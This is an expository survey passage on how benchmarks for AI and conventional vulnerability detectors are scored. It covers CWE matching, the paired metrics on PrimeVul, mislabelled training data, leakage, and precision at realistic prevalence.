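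A window of a few lines works when the flaw has one obvious location, but many flaws don't. In CVE-2016-10129, a vulnerability in the Git library libgit2, a function that receives an empty packet sets a pointer to NULL (no address) and returns "success". Its caller, in another file, then uses the pointer without checking it, which can crash the program. A reviewer could reasonably report the flaw in either file, but a strict matching rule would accept only the listed location and count a report of the other as both a miss and a false alarm.

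Reports that match no listed flaw are hard to score because they may still describe real flaws. Petrovic and colleagues measure precision only on two clean files, where any report is a false alarm, and don't count unmatched reports in the nine vulnerable files as errors. There were no false alarms, so precision is 1.0. With 33 of the 47 flaws found, F1 is 0.83.

This precision figure shows very little. A detector that raised a false alarm in half of all clean files would still have a 25% chance of raising none in two such files. Petrovic and colleagues had also checked their system's detection rules against the same two files while developing it. The unmatched reports could also change the result a lot. If there were 20 and all were wrong, precision would be 33 out of 53, or 62%.

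### Naming the right weakness

A detector that names a CWE gives the developer more to work with, but scoring it requires deciding how close the answer has to be. Exact matching accepts only the CWE number in the test set. This is harsh, because the catalogue is a hierarchy in which broad entries contain narrower ones. For the logging function `record`, the expected answer is CWE-117 (log injection), whose parent is CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping of output). An answer of CWE-116 gets no credit, even though it identifies the problem fairly well.

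Looser matching rules differ in what they accept. To check whether a system has retrieved relevant information about a flaw, Kaniewski and colleagues score it once with exact matching and once with a rule that also accepts the parent or child of the correct CWE. Wang gives partial credit for related entries, such as a heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) in place of a stack-based one (CWE-121). A parent-or-child rule would reject that match because the two entries are siblings.

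No rule based on the hierarchy is entirely fair. CWE-93, which covers line breaks that a program fails to remove, describes the mistake in `record` at least as well as CWE-116 does, but it is neither a parent nor a child of CWE-117.

If an item has several weaknesses, researchers can calculate precision and recall by comparing the set of reported CWEs with the set of true ones. If a file contains CWE-117 and CWE-400 and the detector reports CWE-117 and CWE-79, precision and recall are both 50%. A stricter score gives credit only if the two sets are identical. A set lists each CWE only once, so a detector that finds one of three log injections in a file gets the same credit as one that finds all three.

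Results for different CWEs then have to become one number, and there are two common ways to average them. Suppose a test set has 90 cases of one weakness, of which the detector finds 90%, and 10 cases of another, of which it finds 10%:

| Average | Calculation | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over cases | (81 + 1) / 100 | 82% |
| Over CWEs | (90% + 10%) / 2 | 50% |

The average over cases predicts how the detector will do on code with the same mix of flaws. The average over CWEs shows whether the detector can handle many types of flaw, and it drops sharply if the detector fails on the rare ones. It is also less stable, because finding one more of the ten rare cases would raise it by five points but the average over cases by only one.

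*CLEAR* (2026) scores the choice of CWE separately from the yes-or-no verdict and reports both macro-F1 and weighted-F1. Macro-F1 gives every CWE the same weight, while weighted-F1 weights each by its number of cases. A large difference between the two would suggest that the system relies on the common CWEs.

A detector may correctly label code "vulnerable" for the wrong reason. For example, a detector might flag `record` because the messages have no maximum length, without mentioning line breaks. A yes-or-no score counts this as a true positive, but a developer who followed the advice would leave the log injection vulnerability in place.

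*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* checked the models' reasons by grading their explanations by hand, for 251 functions and four models. An explanation got two points if it named the right type of vulnerability, place and cause, one if it had the right type but the wrong place or an incomplete cause, and none if the type was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified and explained the flaw correctly in 93.6% of cases. These grades are much better evidence than the study's F1 scores, because a model can't get points by always answering "vulnerable".

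*DREA* (2026) uses a model judge to assess the reasoning behind true positives. To validate the judge, two security researchers labelled a sample of cases and agreed with each other 92% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.84).

### Nine flaws in one file

Most benchmarks test for one flaw at a time, but bad code often has several. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether models find all of them. They took long source files from GitHub. For each file, the language model Qwen2.5-32B chose suitable weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, then rewrote the file to introduce one, three, five or nine of them. Five models received the files with definitions of all 25 weaknesses and had to list every CWE they found.

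The results for Qwen2.5-72B on C files were:

| Flaws planted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Files with exactly the right list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 91.0% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 8.4% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 5.2% |

Nearly everything the model reported was correct, but when a file contained nine flaws, it missed more than half of them. As more flaws were planted, the average number it found rose from 0.9 to 1.6, 2.2 and 3.5, much more slowly than the number planted. Pushkar and colleagues describe this as giving up after a few findings, which isn't quite right because the number found kept rising. Scoring only whether the model correctly judged each file to be vulnerable would have hidden the problem, since one correct finding is enough for a correct verdict on the file.

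Some of the decline may come from how the researchers made the files. The paper describes no check that the planted flaws were present. If Qwen2.5-32B introduced only five of nine requested flaws, a detector that found every real flaw and reported nothing else would have a measured recall of only five ninths. The model seems more likely to leave out flaws when it is asked for more of them.

The precision is also suspiciously high. The scoring counts a report of any flaw already in the original file as a false alarm, as the paper acknowledges, yet there are almost no false alarms across thousands of long files from real projects. The researchers also made a set of clean files, but their tables have no results for it, so it is unclear how often the models would report flaws in code that has none.

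Some other results don't fit the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B's recall on Python files rose from 0.51 with one flaw to 0.59 with nine. Mistral Small's Python results are identical to its C results to four decimal places, presumably because of a copying error. Models plausibly do leave long lists of flaws incomplete, but measuring the size of the effect would require a test with confirmed flaws.

### A tolerable rate of false alarms

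A team that can check only a limited number of alerts needs to know how many flaws a detector finds within that limit, which F1 doesn't measure. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced PrimeVul, proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) for this purpose. Many detectors produce a number for each function and flag the functions whose number is above a threshold. To calculate VD-S, researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of clean functions, then measure the share of vulnerable functions it misses, so a lower score is better.

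CodeBERT, a small code model, classified 96% of functions correctly on BigVul, an older dataset, and had an F1 of 0.63. But its VD-S was 82%, meaning it missed 82% of flaws when held to the permitted rate of false alarms. On PrimeVul, the five open models that Ding and colleagues trained missed between 89% and 92%.

Even this limit may be too high for a large project. PrimeVul's full test set has 25,216 clean functions and 695 vulnerable ones, so a rate of 0.5% allows 126 false alarms. A detector that misses 89% of the vulnerable functions finds about 76 of them, so well over half of its alerts could be false. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable rate varies, and the rate used for the score should suit the amount of code and the number of reviewers.

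Wrong labels can distort a score even when the threshold is fixed. When *VulValidate* corrected labels in BigVul, the precision of the LineVul detector fell from 0.91 to 0.47, although the detector and its threshold stayed the same.

VD-S is also hard to apply to chat models, which usually give a verdict without a score whose threshold researchers can adjust. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on pairs of functions. The more recent papers that use those pairs, including *AEGIS* and Kaniewski and colleagues' comparison, don't report VD-S. The published VD-S results are for older models, so they reveal little about how well current models could detect vulnerabilities under a fixed limit on false positives.

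### Telling a flaw from its fix

The vulnerable and fixed versions in each PrimeVul pair share at least 80% of their text. A pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on these pairs but gets none of them right. The two Llama models that had an F1 of 0.67 with GRACE got at most 1% of pairs right.

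Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models in September 2026 on PrimeVul and five other sets of pairs. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, the models got between 7% and 18% right. The largest test used 1,000 pairs from several sources, including PrimeVul:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
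| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |

On balanced test sets like these, F1 mostly measures how readily a model flags code as vulnerable. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the seven models because it flags both versions of most pairs. Qwen3-Coder gets about as many pairs right but has a much lower F1 because it tends to flag neither version. Across all combinations of model and test set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right.

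The share of correct pairs can mislead too. Tossing a coin gets a quarter of them right, more than nearly every model Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, but it also reverses a quarter, while Claude Opus 4.8 reverses hardly any. A detector that flags each function with probability p, regardless of its code, gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. This net score is zero for any detector that guesses this way, 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.8 for Opus, so Opus ranks above Qwen3-8B even though it gets fewer pairs right.

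The net score also shows a small advantage for GPT-4 over random guessing in an older study by Ding and colleagues. GPT-4 got 12.9% of pairs right and reversed 8.3%, for a net score of 4.6 points. Ding and colleagues had concluded that it could not outperform guessing, because guessing got 22.7% of pairs right.

On pairs, the net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, a measure known as Youden's J. Recall is the share of pairs that are correct or flagged twice, and the false positive rate is the share that are reversed or flagged twice, so the pairs flagged twice cancel out. *AEGIS* proposes a system that got 122 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right and reversed 63, for a net score of 59. A rival called ReVD got only 78 right but reversed 10, for a net score of 68. Flagging most functions can't raise the net score by itself, because it leaves as few chances to get a pair right as to reverse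 one. This answers the objection in *AEGIS* that ReVD's frequent flagging inflates its net score by leaving few chances to reverse a pair. The stronger objection to ReVD is that it wrongly flags 58% of the fixed functions, compared with 37% for the new system.

Systems that give the model more than the function itself tend to do better on PrimeVul's pairs. Vul-RAG, the best system in Kaniewski and colleagues' comparison, looks up the causes and fixes of similar past flaws. VulTriage adds descriptions of likely CWEs and of the program's structure. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents Phoenix, which writes a specification of how the secure code should behave and then checks the function against it.

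| System | What it uses besides the function | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven models asked directly | Nothing | 7–18% |
| Vul-RAG with its best open model | Information about past flaws | 22% |
| *AEGIS* | Code from the rest of the project | 28% |
| VulTriage with GPT-4o | CWE descriptions, program structure | 34% |
| Phoenix | A specification based on both versions | 64% |

VulTriage's result may depend on the model, since it reached at most 21% with the open models that Kaniewski and colleagues tried.

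Phoenix's result isn't comparable with the others because one of its agents writes the specification from the vulnerable version, the fixed version, the CVE description and the developers' note about the fix. In these tests, the specification exists only because someone had already found and fixed the flaw. Wang and Huang argue that using this information isn't leakage, because the agent that gives the verdict sees only one version at a time, and that in practice people could write the specifications. Without the specification, the system got 85 of 427 pairs right, or 20%. The 64% measures how well a model can check code against a known requirement, which is useful but much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

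Low pair scores don't prove that models can't find vulnerabilities. The seven models tested did not include Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which led Veracode's October test. None of the seven could run the code or see the rest of the project. Ding and colleagues say that judging a function in isolation may be impossible, because its safety can depend on whether other code has already cleaned the input. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on the pairs in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test.

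Some evidence suggests that small models detect more than their verdicts show. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the numbers the models compute internally while reading code. Among pairs of nearly equal length, it ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one 78% of the time, while the verdicts of the six models they compared were at or slightly above chance. But the classifier seems to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, since it was right only 55% of the time when the fix had removed code instead.

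Models' explanations may also separate them better than their verdicts do. In most published pair tests, small open models score close to leading ones. Cichoń and Dmitruk report gaps of 10 to 15 points when a judge also requires the right explanation. On one such test, Qwen3-4B scored 7.5% and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 22.5%.

Finally, "fixed" means only that the developers repaired one particular flaw. PrimeVul includes the same version of a function from the programming language mruby twice. It counts as clean in one pair because it contains the fix for CVE-2022-0717, and as vulnerable in another because it still has CVE-2022-1276. A model that classifies the function the same way both times must get one of the pairs wrong. Wang and Huang also examined 97 cases in which Phoenix had flagged a fixed function and judged that 17 of them raised genuine security concerns. In one of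 these, from the emulator QEMU, the developers had noted in a comment that the fixed code still needed to detect a buffer that was too short.

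## Wrong labels and leaked test data in detection benchmarks

Recall, precision and the paired scores are reliable only if the labels in the test set are right. Checking a label properly means reading the function, the fix and the CVE report, which is slow. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions. Most large datasets therefore get their labels from a script that reads the history of software projects.

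### One commit, four labels

The labeling script starts from a commit (a recorded set of changes to a project's code) that fixes a known vulnerability. For every function the commit changed, it labels the version before the change as vulnerable. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) explains that BigVul counts the other functions in the same files as clean.

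BigVul labels every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, but Ding and colleagues point out that these fixes often change other functions too. For example, the commit that fixed CVE-2019-11922 in zstd, a compression library, changed four functions. One of them could write past the end of a buffer, and the commit added the missing check. The other three only gained debugging messages, but BigVul labels them as vulnerable too.

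Fixes can also force changes to harmless code. For example, if developers add a buffer-size argument to a function, they also have to edit every function that calls it. The same commit may include unrelated edits, such as new tests or formatting changes. Of the 61 wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found in a sample of 100 from BigVul, 48% came from knock-on changes and 31% from unrelated edits. In the other 21%, the script had picked the wrong commit. That last error caused more than half of the wrong labels in Devign, an older dataset built by searching commit messages for security-related words.

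The "clean" labels are even less reliable, because they mean only that nobody has reported a flaw. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that are labeled clean in one commit and vulnerable in a later one, because someone discovered the flaw in between.

### What a wrong label does to the score

A wrong label moves a verdict into the wrong cell of the two-by-two table:

| | Detector flags it | Detector clears it |
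| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled vulnerable, really clean | Counts as a true positive, should be a false positive | Counts as a false negative, should be a true negative |
| Labelled clean, really vulnerable | Counts as a false positive, should be a true positive | Counts as a true negative, should be a false negative |

Detector A, from the earlier example, flags 15 of 20 functions labelled vulnerable and 10 of 80 clean ones. Suppose 8 of the 20 labels are wrong and A flagged 6 of those 8 functions, so it found 9 real flaws. Detector B finds the same 9 flaws and raises the same 10 false alarms on the clean functions, but it clears all 8 mislabelled ones.

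| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, original labels | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| B, original labels | 47% | 45% | 0.46 |
| A, corrected labels | 36% | 75% | 0.49 |
| B, corrected labels | 47% | 75% | 0.58 |

B is the better detector, but it scores far below A on the original labels. A model trained on labels like these will tend to resemble A, because its training data contains the same mistakes.

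Human audits have found many wrong labels, but their estimates of how many vary widely. In Devign, Croft and colleagues accepted 80% of the "vulnerable" labels they sampled, Risse and colleagues 47%, and Ding and colleagues 24%. Part of the spread comes from how each team defined a correct label. Croft and colleagues counted ambiguous labels as correct, whereas Risse and colleagues rejected the label if a function merely called a vulnerable one. Ding and colleagues also rejected labels when the flaw was spread over several functions.

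Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset in response, using stricter labeling rules. They label a function vulnerable only if it is the only one the commit changed or if the CVE's description points to it. In their samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct.

### Running the code to check the label

The largest audit so far, *VulValidate* (October 2026), tested all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by running code. For each label, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 tried to rebuild the project as it stood immediately before and after the fix. The agent studied the patch, worked out how an attack might succeed and wrote an input meant to trigger the vulnerability. If the input didn't reach the suspect line, the agent revised it and tried again. It then ran the input on both versions under the same conditions.

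For zstd, the agent found an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error. A sanitizer traced the write to one of the four labeled functions. The agent confirmed that function's label and rejected the other three, because the changed lines in those functions had run without causing a fault.

After a failed attack, the agent could reject a label only if it had evidence that the disputed line had run during a relevant attack and that the tool monitoring the program could have detected the flaw. It also needed a reason, based on the source code, why the function did not cause the flaw. If any of this was missing, the label stayed undecided.

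| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels audited | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 |
| Confirmed | 40% | 92% | 56% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43% | 1% | 11% |
| Attacked but undecided | 14% | 6% | 32% |
| Not measured | 3% | <1% | 1% |

PrimeVul's stricter labeling rules evidently reduce wrong labels. DiverseVul is harder to judge because a third of its labels are undecided, so its true share of wrong labels could be much higher than 11%.

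Two of the paper's authors then reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had concluded. By consensus, they agreed with 90% to 92% of its confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of its corrections. But the reviewers had helped write the criteria, so their agreement mainly shows that the agent applied those criteria consistently.

The comparison with earlier human audits is more independent. On 92 BigVul functions, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues 77% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.55). It agreed less well with Croft and colleagues (kappa 0.36). A kappa of 0.55 is only moderate agreement, but the two human teams had the same kappa with each other on the 70 functions they had both checked.

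In most of the disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the agent confirmed a function as vulnerable that they had called secure. The agent confirmed a label if it could trigger any real defect in the function, even one unrelated to the CVE. Risse and colleagues asked whether the function was the source of the vulnerability that the commit fixed. Some of these labels may therefore be correct only because the function contains a different defect from the one the commit fixed.

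### Why precision fell and the AUROC barely moved

LineVul, the older detector whose precision roughly halved on BigVul's corrected labels, uses a threshold of 0.5. *VulValidate* trained it on BigVul's original labels, then scored the same predictions against both the original and the corrected labels. A third test left out the relabelled functions. The rows per 1,000 functions below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

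| LineVul on BigVul | Original labels | Corrected labels | Relabelled functions left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Vulnerable functions per 1,000 | 56 | 29 | 29 |
| True positives per 1,000 | 45 | 23 | 24 |
| False positives per 1,000 | 5 | 27 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| AUROC | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.971 |

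The last row is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

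Correcting the labels halved the number of real flaws LineVul found and raised its false alarms from 5 to 27 per 1,000, so more than half of its reports were now wrong. The AUROC hardly changes, however, even if LineVul ranks the relabelled functions as high as real flaws. It averages over all pairs of a vulnerable and a clean function, and the relabelled functions make up only about 2% of the clean functions in the corrected test.

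LineVul seems to rank the relabelled functions about as high as the vulnerable ones. Adding them to the clean class lowers the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.960, about the drop we would expect if LineVul couldn't distinguish them from vulnerable functions at all. It has probably learned to recognise code that security fixes tend to touch. Anyone who saw the AUROC of 0.96 but didn't also look at precision would miss this.

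Relabelling explains only part of the fall in precision, because the corrected test also leaves out undecided functions, duplicates and functions with conflicting labels. Based on the third column, roughly 15 of the 44 points lost come from changes in which functions the test includes, and the other 29 or about that many come from counting the relabelled functions as clean.

Croft and colleagues had found a similar result with LineVul on a far smaller sample. When they replaced BigVul's labels with their own, LineVul's precision fell by half and its recall didn't change significantly.

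In *VulValidate*, retraining on corrected labels raised F1 on BigVul for four of the five detectors, including LineVul. When the test left out the relabelled functions, only one of the five still improved. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

### The wrong type of weakness

Even when a function is vulnerable, the dataset may give the wrong CWE for it. The official label for the zstd flaw is CWE-362, a race condition (where the outcome depends on the timing of events), but the actual cause is a missing size check.

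Many datasets take their CWE labels from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) audited the NVD's labels for 15,556 CVEs in open-source software. A system of model agents read the CVE report, the patch and the code, and chose the CWE that fitted best. When its choice differed from the NVD's label, another model judged whether the NVD's label was defensible.

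| Verdict on the NVD's label | Share of CVEs |
| --- | --- |
| Matches the system's choice | 49.7% |
| Differs but is defensible, often because it is too broad | 31.4% |
| Conflicts with the evidence | 3.6% |
| Correct, and the system was wrong | 15.3% |

Two of the authors checked all 564 cases in the third row by hand and confirmed 434 of them, or 2.8% of the total. Clear errors are therefore fairly rare, but imprecise labels are about ten times as common. More than 16% of the CVEs have a CWE that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labeling vulnerabilities, such as CWE-20 (improper input validation).

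In many of the confirmed errors, the label describes the consequence of a flaw instead of its cause. In CVE-2026-26014, a program could reuse a nonce, a number that encryption should use only once. The NVD lists the flaw as CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, but the cause is CWE-323, nonce reuse. In other errors, the label gives a similar but incorrect type of flaw. For example, the NVD lists CVE-2022-1160, in the text editor Vim, as an out-of-bounds write, but the sanitizer's report shows an out-of-bounds read.

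These errors limit CWE-level recall. Even a detector that named the best CWE for each of these CVEs would have a recall of at most about 65% under exact matching against the NVD (the first and last rows of the table combined). Also accepting every defensible label would raise this to about 96%. A recall of 60% under exact matching could therefore be close to the best possible score.

The effect on a single CWE can be larger. A detector that correctly reports the Vim flaw as a read loses recall on writes (CWE-787) and precision on reads (CWE-125). If a test set has only five cases of a weakness, one wrong label limits a perfect detector to 80% recall. Giving credit for a parent or child CWE wouldn't fix most of the outright errors, because in 80.5% of the confirmed ones, the label was for a weakness from a different family.

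Datasets also keep old labels after the NVD has revised them. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared three datasets with the NVD as of December 2024 and found that the CWE matched for 75% of samples in PrimeVul, 71% in BigVul and 43% in DiverseVul.

### Duplicates and shortcuts

A detector can also score well on correctly labelled code if that code was in its training data. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into a training part and a test part, and copies of the same function can end up in both. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, and 12.7% in BigVul, had exact copies in the training part. A random split also allows a model to be trained on later code and tested on earlier code, which can't happen in real use. PrimeVul removes exact copies and splits its data by date.

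Duplicates inflate scores much more on some datasets than on others. D2A had an average of 57 copies of each distinct function, and when Croft and colleagues removed the overlap between its training and test data, recall fell from 63% to 5%. The same step made almost no difference on BigVul.

Testing on a different dataset doesn't guarantee new code either. Li and colleagues found that about 70% of PrimeVul's samples also appear in DiverseVul. Across the three datasets in *VulValidate*, about a tenth of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also have a copy labelled non-vulnerable.

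Detectors can also pick up on superficial features of a dataset. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. It did about as well as the best published detectors. Yet none of the 151 functions that they judged truly vulnerable could be identified as vulnerable from its own code alone. Some synthetic test sets contain obvious clues to the answer. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, note that file names in the Juliet test suite include the type of weakness, as in "CWE89_SQL_Injection".

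To measure how well detectors cope with independent data, Li and colleagues built BenchVul. It has 50 vulnerable functions, each with its fix, for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Where real examples were scarce, language models wrote extra ones. Seven researchers reviewed 275 of the pairs and judged 92% of them correct. Half of the functions are vulnerable, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The results for UniXcoder, a small code model, were:

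| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigVul | 78% | 52% |
| CVEfixes | 71% | 61% |
| TitanVul | 58% | 77% |

The model trained on BigVul scores best on its own test data but barely better than guessing on BenchVul, where it flags 91% of the vulnerable functions and almost as many of the fixed ones. Differences in programming language may explain part of the drop, since BigVul is mostly C and C++ and BenchVul covers several languages. But on BenchVul's C and C++ functions alone, the BigVul model still scores only 55%, compared with 71% for a model trained on PrimeVul.

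The model trained on TitanVul scored higher on BenchVul, which shows that scores don't have to fall on new data. But Li and colleagues built both datasets and chose their functions in much the same way, by looking for real fixes that make sense within a single function. A model trained on TitanVul may therefore score higher on BenchVul than it would on other independent code.

### Flaws disclosed after training

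Researchers usually don't know what was in a large language model's training data, so they can't check it for copies of the test data. The training data may include the vulnerable function, its fix and the CVE report. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) identified data leakage as a problem in 57% of the LLM security papers it reviewed.

Researchers usually address leaked test data by testing on vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a collection of Java vulnerabilities, splits its test cases by each model's cutoff date and recommends reporting F1 both for the whole set and for the newer cases alone.

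So far there is little evidence that memorisation raises detection scores much. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested models on Linux kernel flaws from before and after the start of 2025 and found no measurable advantage on the older ones. But the best result was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was almost no room for memorisation to make a difference.

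Their check of the training data found that many of the older CVEs also appear in datasets used to train detectors, but in 84% of these cases the entry would not help a detector on the test, for example because the vulnerable function was missing. Counting shared CVEs can therefore greatly overstate the leakage.

*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight open code models handled inputs they had probably seen with how they handled new ones. Memorisation gave the models a smaller advantage than expected on CVEfixes. This is better evidence, although the leading commercial models could behave differently.

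*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned GPT-4, with worked examples in the prompt, reached an F1 of 0.78 and an MCC of 0.58 on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The baseline without examples had an F1 of 0.44. Because the set-up affects the score this much, a comparison of old and new vulnerabilities is fair only if both are tested with the same set-up.

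A model can score lower on newer vulnerabilities without having memorised the older ones. *CVE-Factory* (2026) examined why coding agents did worse at repairing vulnerabilities from after a model's release. Qwen3-Coder took an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on these, compared with 6.4 on older ones. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how well the models knew the projects, and less to memorised patches. Familiarity could also affect detection, since a model that knows a project well can more easily find any flaw in it, old or new. Separating the two effects would require testing the model on old and new flaws from projects it knows equally well.

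## Searching whole projects: rare flaws and false alarms

Even a detector that does well on correct, unleaked test data can overwhelm a development team with false alarms. Flaws are much rarer in a real project than in most test sets, and precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of examined items that are vulnerable.

Suppose a project has N functions and a share p of them are vulnerable. A detector with recall r reports r × p × N of the vulnerable functions. If its false positive rate is f, it also reports f × (1 − p) × N of the clean ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

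```
precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 - p))
```

A detector with r = 0.80 and f = 0.05 gets these results:

| Vulnerable share | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.7% (PrimeVul's full test set) | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In a project of 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, the detector makes 575 reports, of which 495 are false. Precision and F1 measured on a balanced test set therefore don't carry over to a real codebase.

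Recall and the false positive rate (f) carry over better, because each is calculated within one class. But f could be lower in a whole project, where most code is probably easier to recognize as clean than the clean functions in a paired test, which are near-copies of vulnerable ones. At a prevalence of 1%, cutting f from 5% to 0.5% raises precision from 0.14 to 0.62, whereas raising recall to 100% raises it only to 0.17.

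Prevalence also varies between projects. Korda and Evron ran OpenAnt, their detection pipeline built on Claude models, on eight open-source projects with 64,132 functions and ended up with 190 findings, or one for every 338 functions. OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, had 3 findings in 15,232 functions, and Flowise, a tool for building LLM workflows, had 85 in 3,564. If those findings were all the flaws in the two projects, the detector in the table would have a precision of 0.3% on OpenSSL and 28% on Flowise.

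One remedy is to raise the prevalence of flaws before running the detector. OpenAnt first drops every function it classifies as unreachable by outside input, which leaves 2,281. All 190 findings are in this group, so prevalence rises from 0.3% to 8.3%, which would raise the precision of the detector in the table from 5% to 59%. However, OpenAnt will miss any flaw in the other 61,851 functions.

### Recall without a full list of flaws

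To calculate recall, researchers need to know how many flaws a project has, including undiscovered ones. Nobody knows that number for a sizeable real project, so researchers use substitutes.

The usual substitute is a list of recorded CVEs. This list over-represents flaws that existing methods can find, and a model may have seen the CVE reports in training. Both effects make recall look too high. But flaws that survived years of review may be harder to find than average, which would make recall look too low.

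Researchers can also plant a known number of flaws, as Petrovic and colleagues did with 47 in automotive software. But planted flaws are often simpler than natural ones, which can arise from a mismatch between two parts of a program, so recall is probably higher on planted flaws than on natural ones. The measurement also covers only the types of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

A third method is to run several tools and treat all their confirmed findings as the full list of flaws. Suppose tool A finds 40 real flaws and tool B finds 30, with 20 in common. The pool has 50 flaws, so A's recall appears to be 80%. This is an upper limit, because the pool leaves out any flaws that both tools missed.

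Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, and their correction works here too. A found 20 of B's 30 flaws. If A found the same share of all flaws, its recall is 67% and there are 60 flaws in total. This assumes that the tools find flaws independently. In practice they tend to find the same easy ones, so even 67% is probably too high.

Incomplete lists of known flaws also distort precision. Suppose a tool makes 20 reports on a project. Six match recorded flaws, eight describe real flaws that nobody has recorded, and six are wrong. The true precision is 70%, but a researcher who counts every unlisted finding as false gets 30%. The error is largest for tools that are good at finding new flaws.

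### Eleven tools on known flaws and current code

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured recall on 265 recorded flaws of eight types in C, C++ and Java projects. They measured false warnings separately, by running the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, such as the Linux kernel's networking code. The study first appeared in January 2026, and a revised version includes newer models.

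The comparison covered four conventional analysers, five specialised detectors built around language models, and two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows counts for six of these tools, combined across languages. Its three specialised detectors, RepoAudit, IRIS and INFERROI, also ran on GPT-5.4, and each handles only some of the flaw types.

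| Tool | Recorded flaws found | Warnings about current code | False share of those checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 79% |
| Codex | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 20% |
| INFERROI | 33 of 50 (66%) | 1,068 | 96% |
| IRIS | 33 of 105 (31%) | 268 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 6,874 | 85% |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 (2%) | 453 | 95% |

Claude Code found more of the recorded flaws, but in current code Codex found 35 flaws that appeared to be real and Claude Code found 28. With one run per tool, that difference could be chance. The tools differed much more in false warnings, where Codex had the lower rate. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, and Li and colleagues think the extra checking explains much of Codex's lower false-warning rate.

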